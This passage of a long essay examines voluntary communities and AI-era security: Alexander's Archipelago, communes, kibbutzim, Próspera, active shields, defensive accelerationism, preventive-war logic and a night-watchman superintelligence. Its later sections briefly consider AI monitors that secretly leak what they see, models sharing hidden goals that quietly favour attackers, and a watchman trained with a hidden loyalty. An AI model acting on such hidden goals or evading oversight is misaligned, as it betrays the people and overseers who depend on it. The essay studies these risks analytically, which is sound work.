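When Ruth does ask to leave, she has no money, so taxpayers buy her ticket. The other islands may refuse her, so there has to be a capital that takes everyone. Once travel is free and the capital is open to all, some people will move to escape taxes, so UniGov has to tax movers and record who went where.

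Each step has a good reason, and without them Ruth would have little ability to use her right to leave. Together they produce a state with its own city, several taxes, and embassies, teachers and inspectors among all the communities. Kukathas feared this kind of growth. Alexander imagines that the islanders would be intensely patriotic about UniGov because it protects their differences, and that rival islands would see one another much as America's two main parties do. He admits this is a fantasy. A devout island might be grateful for the army's protection but still hate the weekly lesson on how to leave.

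Even with all this help, perhaps few people would move. Alexander doubts his own scheme on this point, because Americans can already move to Canada or to any of fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, and hardly any do so for political reasons. Property, jobs, friends and family keep them where they are. He thinks the people who do leave a country are mostly very poor refugees or the very rich.

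This weakens one of his main arguments, that the threat of departure would end oppression. A factory owner whose workers can move to a nearby cooperative may have to let them form a union. The owner can ignore the threat if few of them would really go, and completely once machines run the factory. AI could therefore make the right to leave less useful to the people who stay, even if UniGov protected it perfectly.

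Alexander concludes that Archipelago is not a practical solution, partly because the world has no empty frontier, but he would still like to move a little closer to the idea. He defends a conservative Christian law school in Canada that forbade its students to have sex before marriage, because students who dislike the rule can study elsewhere. He also expects people to spend more of their lives in online communities with their own norms. These communities are much easier to leave than an island, but their members still depend on an ordinary state for protection.

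### The argument on LessWrong

*Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, posted by EverythingWrongWithSSC on the internet forum LessWrong, attacks both the scheme and the way Alexander argues for it on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The critic's best questions are about who would serve in the army and command it, and who would choose the teachers and write the lessons. Alexander describes no elections for UniGov and no checks on it, so the islanders would pay taxes to a government in which they had no say. The critic adds that redistribution would greatly increase UniGov's power. Alexander brings up redistribution when he accepts that white separatists could have their own communities. To keep this from repeating the injustices of segregation, he would add reparations, transfers from rich communities to poor ones, and a strong central government that stops any community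 from harming another.

The critic also predicts that communities would break up, because people like strict rules for others more than for themselves. Anyone facing punishment would leave to start a new island, until most islands had one or two inhabitants. But the critic argues that islands must be large to support themselves, and that people would put up with oppression to keep the goods that a large island produces. The critic does not show which of these opposing effects would be stronger. The need for doctors, friends and spare parts would probably stop most communities from shrinking to one or two people.

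Another objection is that we can learn nothing about our world from one with a wizard in it. The critic writes that if dogs were seven feet tall, it would make sense to require training for all of them, but nothing would follow about real dogs. Others replied that no model matches the world completely, and that a good one draws attention to something important. One of them thought Alexander was offering a way to judge decisions, such as whether Texas or California should secede, by whether they would bring the world closer to Archipelago.

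This is a fair defence of the essay as a thought experiment, and it fits Alexander's modest conclusion. But it leaves the questions about control open, because a change that creates more independent communities can also remove them further from the authority that was supposed to make them safe. If Texas seceded, for example, it would become independent without a UniGov above it, and its dissidents would have no embassy to run to.

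### If every island could destroy the rest

Alexander gave UniGov an army suited to stopping invasions, which take time and can be seen coming. His essay does not discuss an island that could kill everyone else with a virus made in a basement. Like Nozick's police, UniGov could respond to such an attack only by punishing it afterward. It would also give a ship to any sect with enough members, including one that welcomed the end of the world.

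The army would therefore have to find weapons before anyone used them. Suppose inspectors visit each of a thousand islands once a year on a random date, and each visit has a 90 per cent chance of finding a secret weapons programme. If a programme takes two years, inspectors visit twice and have a 99 per cent chance of finding it. If superhuman AI cuts the work to a month, there is only a one in twelve chance that a visit falls within that month, and the chance of discovery drops to 7.5 per cent. To get back to 99 per cent, inspectors would have to visit every island twice a month, making 24,000 visits a year instead of 1,000, and it would be simpler to watch all the islands all the time.

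Such an army would be more like a permanent inspection force that also had bombers. Even an island without electricity, which could hardly build the weapon, would have to let inspectors confirm that it had no electricity. UniGov would already have embassies and teachers on every island, so it could take on this role quite easily. Who commands the army would then matter more than anything in the islands' charters.

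The role-playing game that Archipelago grew out of had a different solution. Alexander belonged to an online group that invented countries, some with knights on horseback and others with starships a mile long, and nobody could explain why the starships had not conquered the knights. In 2011 he started a parallel game with a world government that had superhuman powers. About two dozen people joined, and their countries ranged from monastic orders to tribes of cannibals. Each country chose the level of technology and magic its people thought best. The government then enclosed each country in a field that kept it at that level and protected it from the others. In the later essay, the wizard can still strike down anyone who starts a war, but he prefers to leave this to UniGov's army.

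A low enough limit on technology deals with the virus in the basement better than an army does. If each island could choose its own level, as in the game, a hostile one could choose the highest. A limit that made everyone safe would have to ban private superintelligence or allow it only under UniGov's supervision, which some people would see as losing the future they wanted most. Whoever controlled the limit would also have a decisive advantage over every island. In the game, Alexander controlled it. He had given himself absolute power, and he recalls trying to shape the game's history more than some players liked. Those players could quit, but people in a real archipelago could only move to another island under the same government.

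## Communes, kibbutzim and Próspera: how chosen communities have fared

Alexander tested his archipelago only in a game, but people have founded communities of their own design for centuries, usually inside a state that kept the peace. Americans started hundreds of communes in the nineteenth century. Jewish settlers in Palestine, and later Israelis, built more than 250 kibbutzim. Since 2020, a company has run Próspera, a zone with many of its own laws, on a Honduran island. These cases offer some evidence of how Nozick's filter works in practice.

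### Religious and secular communes

In *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000), the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared how long 200 American communes of the period had lasted. Some were religious, such as those of the celibate Shakers, and others were secular, including socialist villages based on the plans of Owen and Fourier. The religious communes lasted 25 years on average and the secular ones just over six. Twenty years after their founding, 39 per cent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones. If the closure rates were constant, about 5 per cent of the remaining religious communes and 13 per cent of the remaining secular ones closed each year.

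Sosis measured only how long communes lasted. A commune that unhappy members abandoned after two years counts as short-lived in his figures, though by Nozick's standard the filter worked.

His explanation is that strict rules deter idlers, who in a commune that shares its harvest equally would eat as well as those who work. According to *costly signalling* theory, people who only want free meals will not give up meat, tobacco and sex to get them. Those who accept the rules show that they are committed, so members can trust one another to work.

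Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this theory on 30 religious and 53 secular communes. They counted the costly demands each commune made on its members, such as taboos on certain foods, limits on possessions and restrictions on contact with outsiders. The religious communes made more than twice as many demands as the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the number of demands made no clear difference to how long secular communes lasted.

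So strictness alone does not hold a community together. Sosis suggests that believers treat a religious rule as sacred and do not keep asking whether it is worth following, while members of a socialist commune may well question a ban on coffee. Survival could also explain strictness, since a commune that lasts for fifty years has more time to add rules. Some rules also make it harder to leave, as well as testing commitment. If a commune bans letters, a member who has not written to her relatives for ten years may have nowhere to go. We cannot tell from the figures how much of the strict communes' survival came from commitment and how much from a lack of alternatives.

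Religion may also matter less than Sosis's first comparison suggests. The sociologists Bader, Mencken and Parker (not the Bader who wrote on Nozick) studied the survival of 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000. When they took several other characteristics into account, which most earlier researchers had not done, religion had no significant direct effect. A commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land did predict survival. Religion could still help indirectly, for instance if believers find it easier to recruit members or buy land. Five years is also a short period in which to detect an effect that took decades to appear in the nineteenth century.

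### Who leaves a kibbutz

The kibbutzim are a better test of equal sharing because they lasted long enough for several generations to grow up in them. Settlers founded the first, Degania, in 1910. In a traditional kibbutz, the engineer and the cook received the same income, nobody owned a house, and everyone ate in a common dining hall. Around 2010, about 120,000 people lived in 268 kibbutzim, though most kibbutzim no longer shared everything equally.

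The economist Ran Abramitzky identified three reasons to expect such a community to fail. Its most able members may leave because they can earn more elsewhere. People who earn little outside have the most to gain by joining. Members who stay may work less, since extra effort hardly changes their income.

His data show the first two. In *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, he followed individuals as they entered and left kibbutzim. People who left were more educated than those who stayed. Leavers with little schooling went on to earn wages that suggested abilities their schooling did not reveal. People who joined had earned less beforehand than people who did not, and this difference was largest among the educated. According to a review of *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, Abramitzky's later book, his figures on departures should be generalised with care because they cover only 1983 to 1995.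 A financial crisis in those years gave people unusual reasons to leave.

The loss of able members was also slow. The kibbutz population grew until 1990, and for many years members lived better than the average Israeli. Equal sharing also helped able people by insuring them against illness, injury and bad luck. Many founders joined too young to know whether they would become engineers or cooks. Their children knew more about their prospects and generally believed less in socialism.

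### What kept members in

Kibbutzim reduced the first two problems by making it hard to join and expensive to leave. According to Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*, newcomers went through long trial periods, and members who left received no share of the common property. Abramitzky told the magazine that people who left could take their skills with them but not their houses.

Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, found that this common property discouraged members from leaving, because the more a kibbutz owned, the more they gave up by going. He could test this because many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily before the crisis of the late 1980s, and the crisis hurt some much more than others. Those that stayed wealthier lost fewer members and remained more equal. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of rich and poor kibbutzim, although those with the worst debts may already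 have been less well run or less united.

A loss of wealth threatens a kibbutz's equality by giving its highest earners a reason to leave. In an invented example, 20 engineers each produce 60 a year, 80 other members each produce 35, and everyone receives the average of 40. An engineer could earn 60 in the city, 20 more than she receives now, but she stays if the house, pool and other common property are worth 25 a year to her. If their value to her fell below 20, she would gain by leaving.

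Then a debt crisis cuts their value to 10, and leaving becomes worthwhile. If all the engineers go, the others are left with 35 each. If the kibbutz instead pays each engineer 50, the engineers have no reason to leave, and the others get 37.5 each. The cooks and farmhands are therefore better off accepting unequal pay.

By 2004, most real kibbutzim had made a similar choice, letting members keep part of what they earned and using the rest to fund a safety net. Only about 15 per cent still shared all income equally. Belief also made a difference. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep full equality than those in the other.

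This makes it harder to choose a common code. A rule giving every leaver a full share of the common property would have helped many people who wanted to leave, such as the Hutterites who lost their case in Canada. But in the example it would have removed the engineers' reason to stay even before the crisis, because they could have taken the value of the house and the pool with them. Equal sharing would then survive only among people who believed in it strongly or had nothing to gain by leaving.

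Kibbutz members could see the alternatives to kibbutz life. Their young people served in the army at 18 alongside other Israelis, and some members worked outside and handed over their salaries to the kibbutz. Staying was therefore a more informed choice than staying in a commune that banned letters, even if members were not financially free to leave.

### Próspera and the state above it

Communes and kibbutzim lived mostly under ordinary national law, while Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, set out to replace much of it. The zone is run by a company, Honduras Próspera, which is led by the financier Erick Brimen and backed by Silicon Valley investors. This makes Próspera perhaps the nearest thing yet to one of Yarvin's realms. Unlike a realm, it is subject to a national government, whose policy has changed several times.

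Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which strongly opposes zones like Próspera, recounts how they began. In 2011, the Honduran Congress amended the constitution to allow "charter cities", an idea promoted by the American economist Paul Romer. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in October 2012. Two months later, Congress dismissed four of the judges who had opposed it. In 2013, Congress passed a new constitutional amendment and a law creating Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). These could have their own taxes, courts, labour rules and police. Próspera was the first to open, almost seven years later.

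People moved to Próspera or invested in it by choice, but other Hondurans had not agreed to have it there. Residents of Crawfish Rock, the village next door, feared that the state would take their land to enlarge the zone, though the company denied wanting it. Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after campaigning against the zones, and in April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution but never held the second vote needed to complete the change.

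Honduras Próspera argued that the state had guaranteed its legal position for fifty years. In December 2022, it brought a claim for about $10.7 billion, about a third of Honduras's GDP that year, at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between states and foreign investors. Castro's government withdrew from ICSID in 2024, but the case continued because a state that leaves remains bound by the consent it gave earlier. That September, the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start.

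The next government, which took office in January 2026, was friendlier to foreign investors. Honduras's return to ICSID took effect on 16 August, according to Mason (2026), in *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court*. But the government did not restore the zones. Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, described them in September as still legally void.

El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reported in June that Próspera was strengthening its hold on its territory despite the court's rulings. In July, Próspera agreed to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

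In September, Próspera swore in its own "civil prosecutor". Dagoberto Aspra, the official who represents the Honduran state in court, had been considering talks with the company (Lopez, 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal*). Instead, he filed a criminal complaint accusing two people connected with the appointment of treason and usurping public functions. Aspra argues that the Supreme Court's ruling leaves every appointment by the zone without legal force (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). Aspra also expected the arbitrators to visit Honduras in October to inspect the company's investments.

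Próspera responded to the complaint by proposing talks with the state and other Honduran institutions (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). The National Anti-Corruption Council had already asked for talks on what should happen to the zones after the ruling (Sarmiento, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*, 2026). By late October, Tercera Información was describing a new campaign to revive the zones and popular movements mobilising against it.

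Each side has a reasonable complaint. Investors spent money relying on a promise that the state broke within a decade. But the Congress that made the promise had first removed the judges who were blocking it, and it is hard to see why a later Congress should be bound by such a bargain for fifty years. Nozick's framework assumes that the minimal state will respect the communities' independence. In Honduras, the state was a party to the dispute, and its voters had never agreed to the framework.

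The arbitrators do not solve this problem. They can order Honduras to pay, but they have no police to protect the zone and cannot make its laws valid again. The threat of a large bill may make a government more cautious, and may be one reason Honduras has gone to court rather than sent in soldiers. But it would do little to restrain a government that did not care about foreign investors or could not pay.

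### When a commune attacked its neighbours

The communes in these studies, the kibbutzim and Próspera have all been too weak to overpower their host countries or ruin every other community. We can therefore learn a good deal from their history about idleness, wealth and broken promises, but almost nothing about how to keep heavily armed communities at peace. People in chosen communities have, however, occasionally attacked outsiders.

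In the early 1980s, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh built a town on a ranch in Oregon and clashed with the county over land use. In 1984, some of them put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, a nearby town, to test a plan to make voters too ill to vote in a county election. They made 751 people sick, but nobody died.

Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Investigators found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory only a year later, after Rajneesh had publicly accused his own former deputies. Two of the commune's leaders went to prison, and the commune broke up. The delay in finding the culprits was not disastrous because salmonella rarely kills healthy adults and the outbreak did not spread far.

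## Many defended communities with no common government

The Oregon poisoners went to prison because their commune was subject to a state. Some technologists think communities could keep one another in check without a state above them, as long as each is well defended and none grows much stronger than the rest. Yarvin's patchwork also has no government above its realms, but it relies on owners who prefer profit to war. The technologists' newer proposals rely more on secure computers, sensors that detect weapons, and defences that many parties hold at once.

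The most detailed version comes from people at the Foresight Institute, a Californian research organisation. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann set it out in 2017 in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* and later expanded it in a book, *Gaming the Future*. They want to stop cheap weapons from letting a few people kill everybody, without creating a world government whose rulers could turn its weapons and surveillance on everyone. The book's chapter *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* argues that so much power would attract people who want to abuse it, and that even good rulers would become targets for extortion. If such a government destroyed itself, it might destroy civilisation too.

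### Watchers that watch each other

Their alternative is an *active shield*, nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's term for a network of machines that detects attacks and responds automatically. Many parties would each own part of the network. Every part would look for weapons and monitor the other parts. If one misused its force, the others would combine to shut it down.

Nuclear weapons are fairly easy to find, since the facilities are large and hardly anyone has a private reason to handle uranium. Biological weapons are harder to find because making them takes only a small laboratory with ordinary equipment. Peterson and colleagues admit that preventing such attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. They reject ordinary surveillance because governments abuse it. The writer David Brin has suggested letting everyone watch everyone else, which might restrain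 abuse but would end privacy. Peterson and colleagues prefer automatic monitors that reveal information to people only when it meets criteria agreed in advance, much as a sniffer dog reacts to explosives in a suitcase and ignores everything else.

It would be hard to know whether the monitors were keeping what they learned secret. The other monitors can see if one of them attacks somebody, but not if it quietly passes on what it has learned about a monastery. The Foresight Institute hopes cryptography can solve this, for instance by letting a monitor prove, without revealing what it saw, that it followed the rules.

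This design has no common government but keeps a kind of watchman. Peterson and colleagues write that the shield would maintain "an effective monopoly of force" and enforce rules of voluntary dealing. It would have a common code and could use force against any community, though no single person would command it. If it also enforced voluntary dealing inside communities, it would have to determine whether members were staying by choice, which Kukathas did not want outsiders to do.

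Command of the shield is hard to share. Suppose thirty communities run it, and twenty must agree before it uses force. Any twenty could conquer the other ten, and any eleven could prevent a response to a real attack. If only ten had to agree, it would take twenty-one to block a response, but any ten could start a war. Requiring more communities to agree makes abuse harder but also makes obstruction easier. There may also be fewer independent checks on the shield than there seem to be. If all thirty communities use the same AI model, one hidden fault could turn every part of the shield against them.

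### Secure computers and voluntary trade

An attacker who broke into the shield's computers could take over everyone's weapons. Peterson and colleagues think people can build computers secure enough to prevent this, because mathematicians can prove that a program does only what its specification allows. Their main example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has such a proof and withstood an attack by professional testers. If the proof and its assumptions are correct, a more intelligent attacker has no advantage, so software that is secure before superhuman AI arrives should remain secure afterwards.

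The proof assumes that the hardware works as designed, but a manufacturer might have added a secret way in, perhaps on a government's orders. An AI might also persuade someone to give it access. Peterson and colleagues doubt that people are so gullible, which seems optimistic when ordinary fraudsters trick people into revealing their passwords every day. They are more pessimistic about whether people will adopt secure systems, and say that a security measure costing even 3 per cent more than an insecure alternative is very unlikely to spread widely. They therefore suggest building secure systems alongside the old ones until they can take over, as personal computers did with mainframes.

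If AIs cannot steal or threaten, they have to trade for what they want. Peterson and colleagues describe civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people, firms and machines that make requests of one another and mostly deal voluntarily. On this view, adding many AIs with different goals would be safer than trying to give one all-powerful AI perfect values.

Trade helps only people who have something to offer, and human labour may lose nearly all its value. Peterson and colleagues therefore support Drexler's idea of an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space. They propose keeping most of each share in trust at first, so that inexperienced owners could not lose it all at once. The shares could give even a poor community some bargaining power. But a village cannot defend an asteroid by itself, so its property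 would be worth little unless the shield protected it.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached a similar position through different reasoning. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. His approach, *defensive accelerationism*, or d/acc, is to deliberately speed up technologies that make defence easier, especially those that individuals and small groups can run for themselves. One of his examples, according to Unchained's account of the essay, is Switzerland, where mountains helped small self-governing communities survive. Better defensive technology might similarly protect communities on flat land.

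By January 2025, Buterin was imagining a future in which a disease that might once have been five times worse than Covid causes no crisis, because communities monitor their air and quickly update their vaccines. Bitcoinist reports that he wanted to prioritise tools that give power to individuals rather than governments. In *My response to AI 2027*, published that July, Buterin (2025) applied the idea to a well-known scenario in which a hostile AI kills humanity. Cancer and even ageing are cured by 2029 in that scenario, and Buterin asked why people would not have much better defences too.

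They would, if their AI was really on their side. But companies train the leading models with similar methods and data, so the models might share hidden goals. A defender whose AI secretly favoured the attacker might get a useless vaccine, or none.

Buterin's latest statement, from November 2026, is a reply to Scott Alexander, the creator of Archipelago. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defended a fallback called Plan C in case the world cannot agree to pause AI development. Under Plan C, companies that take the danger seriously would build up a lead and then pause together to make their AI safe. They would release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

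Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, answers that people should use only methods that would make the world better if everybody used them. The plan he opposes makes sense to people who think they are the good side, but their rivals may think the same of themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he expects that several laboratories following such a plan would see one another as threats and start an arms race. He proposes public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, though such oversight brings back some common authority. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his argument.

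### Why a community might attack first

Even if everyone agrees that a shared shield would be good, one side may be able to deploy its part first and use it to conquer the others. Fear of this could lead even a peaceful community to attack first. Peterson and colleagues say they see no simple answer.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how such wars can happen even when both sides are well informed and rational. War is destructive, so there is usually some agreement both sides would prefer to fighting. But a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep the agreement once it can demand more. Fearon called this a *commitment problem*.

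In an invented example, East and West share an income of 100 a year for two years. If they fight, the winner takes all the income from then on, and each side suffers 10 in damage. East has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year. West is building a better AI, so next year East's chance will fall to 20 per cent.

If East attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, and West can expect 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Both would do better with a deal that gave East 155 over the two years and West 45. But even if East received all 100 in the first year, it would still be due 55 in the second, leaving West with 45. By then West could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would break the deal. The most East can count on from peace is 100 in the first year and 30 in the second, a total of 130. That is 20 less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

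East would wait if West were growing more slowly. If East still had a 60 per cent chance of winning next year, West could expect only 30 from a war then. East could therefore keep up to 70 that year, and 170 in all. In this example, East gains by attacking now only if its chance of winning will fall below 40 per cent by next year.

Fast AI progress makes such sudden shifts more likely. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin pointed out that exponential growth leaves the ratio of power between two sides unchanged, while faster-than-exponential growth widens a small lead. A six-month lead makes an AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if their abilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month.

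Another chapter of *Gaming the Future*, Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, warns that a state might start a war to stop an all-powerful AI if the state believes somebody is about to build one, even if building one is impossible. *The Singleton Paradox* raises a similar possibility of war between those who have such an AI and those still trying to develop one.

Good defences can remove the reason to attack. If East had only a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year, it could expect 90 from the war on average, less than the 100 West could offer it this year alone. West could then keep the peace however fast West was growing.

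AI might also make promises more credible. The Foresight Institute suggests using AI agents whose code everyone can read, so that others can check how they will behave. West could give control of its weapons to an agent that would never attack first. But East would still need inspections to check that West had no second AI and could not replace the agent later.

### What happens when both sides invest more

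In the example, peace depends on how often attackers win, which may change as both sides get better AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that rising investment by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. If two small armies face each other across a long border, an invader can slip through a gap. If both armies grow, the defender can eventually guard the whole border.

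They argue that the search for software flaws may follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently, each with the same chance, p, of finding any given flaw. The defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. On average, there are 100 × p × (1 − p) of these.

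| Chance of finding each flaw | Average number of flaws the attacker can use | Chance that it can use at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them, and after that the defender benefits. But if the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a disaster, the defender is not safe until it finds nearly all of them.

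Slow repairs make this worse. If there are 100 flaws and the defender fixes only 80 per cent of those it finds, 20 remain open even when both sides find them all. If it fixes half or fewer, better searching by both sides always helps the attacker. A community that cannot repair its software quickly may therefore be worse off when everyone gets a better AI.

Disease may not follow this pattern. A program has a limited number of flaws, and fixing one removes it for good, but an attacker with better tools might keep producing new diseases that each need their own vaccine. Clean indoor air and protective equipment are more promising because they work against many diseases, including new ones.

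### How evenly AI has spread

A system of mutual defence needs many communities with comparable AI. Progress towards this has been considerable. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, and the best of these, which are Chinese, are only some months behind the best public models. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. By 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

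A gap of months may be harmless now, but it would matter much more if progress sped up as in the example of the 64-fold lead. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. And a community needs computers as well as a model, because a village that can run ten copies of Kimi is no match for a company that can run a hundred thousand.

Wider access also gives attackers better tools. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot cannot withdraw the model once people have downloaded it.

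According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, open weights are the only way a user can truly own an AI, but they also make it impossible to keep the AI from criminals. Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that concentrated power is the greater danger and that people defending critical infrastructure need broad access to AI. He is right that a town cannot test its water system with a model that refuses to look for flaws, but a model that will look for them can also help the town's enemies.

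### Whether AI has favoured attackers

AI has become good at repairing software as well as breaking it. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated security systems. Together the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of those 54, or about 80 per cent. The contest did not require them to install fixes on working infrastructure such as a power grid.

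Installing fixes can be slow and risky. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that organisations were racing to repair flaws that AI had found, and that the repairs could themselves cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such repairs for a November outage at the National Security Agency.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. Both companies plan to finish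 their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

A few days earlier, eight technology companies, including these two, had joined the US government in urging a rapid move to the newer cryptography, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197*. So a defence already exists, but the difficulty is getting everyone to adopt it, much as Peterson and colleagues found with secure software.

The discovery is also evidence against spreading AI evenly. Defenders have time to prepare because two companies with a lead over most others found the weaknesses and kept the details secret. If every community had the same models, an aggressive one might have found them just as early. Mowshowitz similarly warns that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. But two companies and one government now know about weaknesses in systems that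 others may still rely on, and everyone else has to trust them not to exploit those weaknesses.

### When communities could do without a single watchman

A lead can therefore protect the other communities or help the leader conquer them, depending on how long it lasts. Suppose the leader finds a dangerous flaw six months before anyone else and immediately tells everyone how to fix it. If the others need two months to install the fix, they are safe four months before anyone else could find the flaw. If they need a year, they are exposed for six months.

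The lead must also be too short for the leader to gain a decisive advantage. If that would take three years, a six-month lead is safe. But if faster AI cut that time to one month, mutual defence would fail, because any lead long enough for the others to repair their software would also be long enough for the leader to conquer them.

The communities also have to stay fairly equal in size. The Foresight Institute warns that the general expectation that parties will deal voluntarily may break down if one grows almost as large as all the others together. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, nobody could stop a community from growing that large through peaceful trade. The others could form a defensive alliance early, but attacking the community before it had harmed anyone would be the kind of preventive war that Nozick ruled out.

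These conditions look easiest to meet in computing, where a correct proof can stop even a superhuman attacker and people can easily copy a repair. They are much harder to meet for a disease that spreads before anyone notices it. Retaliation cannot deter a sect whose members want to die with everyone else, so the other communities need either defences that let most people survive its attack or monitors that find the weapon in time.

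## One AI that keeps the peace on Earth

The strongest states could build one superintelligence to watch everybody, instead of having many communities watch one another. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 LessWrong post, goes through the duties such an AI would have. Its author, an AI alignment researcher, took the name from Nozick's minimal state and wrote the post after a week's visit to Forethought, which does not endorse it. The author later learned that Eric Drexler, who coined the term "active shield", and the researcher David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022.

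The author imagines the United States and China racing to build superintelligence. People expect to go, within a year or two, from making most important decisions themselves to living with a superintelligence. This transition is dangerous however widely AI spreads. If many people have it, a few may use it to make a plague, and if one country is about to gain a decisive advantage, another may start a nuclear war to prevent that. The author assumes that researchers have more or less solved *alignment*, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its builders intend. A leading power, or several powers under a treaty, could then build an AI whose main job is to keep the peace.

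### What the AI would do

The AI would prevent invasions, genocides and large biological attacks, and leave ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would tell Russia that it could not win. If Russia went ahead anyway, the AI would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. Nozick's minimal state also protects against force, but it protects individuals, while this AI would mainly protect countries from one another and would have no duty to help a woman whose government will not let her leave.

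To find a hidden virus, the AI would have to watch laboratories and perhaps homes. The author wants as little surveillance as possible and guesses that this problem is manageable. A commenter suggested using AI inspectors that look only for self-replicating weapons. Their operators can erase everything except the report on weapons, whereas a human inspector can't forget the love letters he saw. Another commenter replied that nobody has reason to trust a promise to search only for weapons, and that once such searches were normal, people would be tempted to use them for other purposes. Nozick's rules also don't allow searches of people who have given no cause for suspicion, even if the searches are perfectly discreet.

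The AI would also stop anyone from training a rival superintelligence, unless it could first make sure that the rival would not do anything it would want to prevent. Nozick would let a state block an AI that might attack on its own, but not one that would merely make its owner strong. To avoid holding everyone else back forever, the AI would keep improving itself and raise the limit on other AIs as it did so. Under the proposal, it could earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. That would give it a conflict of interest, because it would be deciding which AIs could exist while competing with their owners for business.

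Some of the watchman's duties have little to do with force. If Singapore bought a large part of the universe and sent probes to settle it, the watchman would stop them. The author compares such early claims on space to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the rest of the galaxy. Nobody today should honour that treaty, because its signatories did not speak for later generations or understand what they were giving up. Nozick's theory of property is more permissive, since it lets people take unowned things if this leaves nobody else worse off.

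One commenter thought this duty unnecessary because states ignore absurd old claims, as most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided newly discovered lands between Spain and Portugal. But those two countries could not occupy everything they claimed. Machines that reached a star system first and built defences there might be much harder to ignore.

The watchman would also prevent lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. A minimal state could free people held by force, but it could not stop a community from freely adopting a constitution that bars all amendments.

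Finally, the watchman would ban extortion between countries. In the proposal's example, the United States threatens to draw many pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Drawing a picture is not force, but the threat resembles the blackmail that Nozick thought a state could forbid. To enforce the ban, the watchman would have to judge the motives behind a threat. The commenter who mentioned Tordesillas also objected that most negotiation uses some kind of leverage, and that no major country would give it up.

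### Would the great powers agree?

The author claims that every major power could support some version of the plan. The powers would first negotiate a document listing the watchman's duties, then check that the watchman's builders had trained it on that document and had not given it a hidden loyalty. The author thinks it realistic that each power would mostly trust this process.

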